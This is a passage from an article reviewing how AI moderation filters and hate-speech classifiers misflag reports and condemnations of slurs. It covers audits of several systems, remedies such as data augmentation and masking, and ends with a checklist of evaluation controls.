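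| White | 1.29 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 5.15 |
| Non-Christian | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

OpenAI had trained its filter on similar templates. According to Proebsting and colleagues, this brought the effect of identity words close to zero for most groups but failed for words about sexual orientation. Since "straight" is affected as well as "gay", the filter may be reacting to sex as a topic more than to a minority. The last row is the most informative for reports of harm, because words for non-Christian religions had no such effect in any of these four systems when they stood in a bare template. The trouble in real posts therefore probably comes from the surrounding text, which balancing the identity words alone wouldn't fix.

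For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built about 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with stock phrases, and scored them with seven systems on a scale from 0 to 1. About 319,000 were positive. Most systems gave the positive sentences without slurs an average hate score below 0.02, but Mistral's moderation filter and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's filter scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral's filter and Google's Perspective seem to use the group's name as a main signal, while OpenAI's filter relies more on the sentence's wording and sentiment.

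The systems also disagreed widely about positive sentences that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's filter gave scores from 0.018 to 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate speech, but some could come from members of the group who have reclaimed the word, so it is hard to say which system was right.

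Both habits would fail people who report being called a slur. A filter that reacts to the slur will flag "He called me a [slur] and I went home in tears". A filter that allows slurs only when the sentiment is positive will flag it too. The test contains friendly sentences with slurs but no unhappy sentences that report slurs, so OpenAI's low scores don't show that its filter would let this post through. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching says it is "highly likely" that platforms such as Facebook and X already use these or similar systems, or are seriously considering them.

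The systems in both audits are now old. Wang and Song tested four models from 2026 on HateCheck sentences that are identical except for the group named. They compared each group's errors with the average for the other six groups. GLM-5.3-Flash's apparent bias came partly from differences in the sentences for each group. Across all harmless sentences, it flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. Eight of its 13 false positives contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

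The remaining bias mostly led to missed hate speech rather than false positives. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Giving the models a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. Identity words by themselves therefore seem to cause few false positives in these four models. But only 96 harmless sentences exist in all seven versions, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

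### What the remedies achieved

Most remedies change the training data. Measuring both missed harm and false positives helps in judging them, because a model that simply flags more posts will miss less harm but produce more false positives. Both errors can fall if the model gets better at distinguishing harmful posts from harmless ones.

Dixon and colleagues expanded a comment filter's training data with 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used words like "gay" harmlessly. For each of about 50 identity words, they measured the gap between the word's false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding random passages left it at 77.72. Each gap is at most 1, so 50 words can't total more than 50, and the figures presumably cover all ten training runs. That would make the average gap about 15 percentage points before and 10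 after. The corresponding total for false negatives also fell, and the filter did as well as before on ordinary comments.

This was an improvement, but the filter may not have learned to use context. A model trained on an encyclopedia article about gay rights can learn that "gay" can be harmless in calm prose, but not that "he said he hates all gay people" can be harmless too. The test sentences included no such reports.

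In 2022, Sen and colleagues trained BERT to detect sexism and hate speech, first without minimally edited pairs and then with them. The last column below, calculated from their error rates, averages the share of harmful posts caught and the share of harmless posts let through.

| Test | False positive rate | False negative rate | Average of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, EXIST tweets with gender words | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 | 60.0% → 65.0% |
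| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 55.5% → 55.0% |
| Hate speech, tweets with identity words | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 | 60.0% → 66.5% |
| Hate speech, all of HateCheck | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 | 70.5% → 89.5% |

In the second row, the edits reduced one kind of error but increased the other. In the two tests on tweets, the model improved modestly but also became more likely to flag. Both kinds of error fell only in the last row. Among the sentences the model newly got right there, Sen and colleagues found examples such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They point out that 55% of the hate speech edits changed an emotional word like "adore" or "hate". Those edits probably taught the model something useful about sentiment, but this may help little with reports of insults, which rarely contain words like "adore". The result may also overstate how well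 the method works, because Bertie Vidgen worked on both HateCheck and the training data, and the two may be similar in style.

In 2023, Sen and colleagues compared human edits with those of three programs by training RoBERTa on them and testing it on up to five datasets from other sources. Human edits helped most for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits helped most for sexism. Two of the researchers read samples and found that 14% of ChatGPT's sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits hadn't changed the label. ChatGPT also changed about 12 words or word pieces per sexist message, while people changed 2.4. For example, it changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers". A model trained on such edits might learn to treat stilted politeness as a sign that a message is harmless.

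Today's models would surely make fewer such mistakes, but the 2023 comparison gives only an overall macro-F1 for each test, so it doesn't show whether the edits reduced errors or replaced one kind with another. Sen and colleagues warn that even effective edits tend to tie identity words more closely to the hateful label.

Another option is to mask identity words by replacing every group name with the same tag. A filter would then have to treat "I can't stand women like you" and "I can't stand trans people like you" alike. Published tests of this on reports of harm are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Wiegand and colleagues, who deleted 25 topic words such as "football" from Waseem and Hovy's data. Macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 words used to search for the tweets instead lowered it to 76.3. These drops show how much the classifier had relied on a few words,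 but Wiegand and colleagues didn't test whether deleting them improved its performance on other tweets.

Masking identity words doesn't help a model tell a report, such as "He said all [group] are vermin", from an insult, such as "All [group] are vermin", because both lose the same word. If the replacement tag is more common in abuse than elsewhere, the model can also learn it as a new shortcut. Chiril and colleagues took this risk when they replaced place names with a shared tag.

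In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the link between words and labels. They had language models write 364,261 posts in which each target and hostile phrase appeared about as often in hateful posts as in harmless ones. They then replaced three quarters of a set of real training posts with these. One type of model labelled whole posts, while the other marked the hostile phrases, the targets and any words of disapproval, and a fixed rule turned these marks into a label.

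The models that labelled whole posts and the ones that marked phrases both improved slightly on new combinations of targets and phrases, with F1 rising from about 46.5 to between 49 and 50. Two of the eight tests contained only harmless posts in which the writer mentions something hateful and then disapproves of it, as in "I'm so disappointed in him". The whole-post models improved on these tests, but the phrase-marking models got worse. Calabrese and colleagues explain that the balanced data helped the phrase-marking models spot hostile phrases in unfamiliar places, so they triggered the rule for hate more often.

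Marking phrases therefore shifted the errors onto people who condemn hate. The whole-post models may have learned to recognize disapproval, but a model can also do better on a test that contains no hateful posts by flagging fewer posts overall. The whole-post models' score on real posts fell by about 12%. A specialist who checked a sample of the test posts found that only 76% were labeled correctly, so small gains are hard to trust.

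### A checklist

Before accepting a claim that an encoder can separate reports of harm from harmful statements, a reader should look for these controls:

1. **Separate counts.** The researchers give the false positive rate for reports and for condemnations, as well as an overall score.
2. **A simple rival.** They run a word-counting classifier on the same data and list the words that best predict each label. If "football" or "salon" is near the top, they add posts that use the word in the other class.
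3. **No search phrases.** They delete the phrases they used to find the posts and test the model again.
4. **New authors and forums.** No author or conversation appears in both training and test data, no author supplies more than a few posts, and each forum supplies both classes.
5. **Matched form.** Reports and harmful statements have similar topics, lengths, tenses and punctuation, and both classes include first-person stories.
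6. **Minimal pairs in both directions.** The test includes insults, reports of the same insults, and quotations that the writer approves of. The model gets credit only if it labels the whole set correctly.
7. **Swapped identities.** The researchers change only the group in a sentence and compare both kinds of error.
8. **A second source.** They test the model on posts from another platform, check that both teams of annotators treated reports in the same way, and use posts newer than the model's training data.
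9. **Both errors after any remedy.** They show that false positives on reports fell without a matching rise in missed harm.
10. **Evidence of use.** If they claim that the model uses attribution or narrative role, they remove that information from its vectors and show that it makes more errors on reports than after random damage of the same size.
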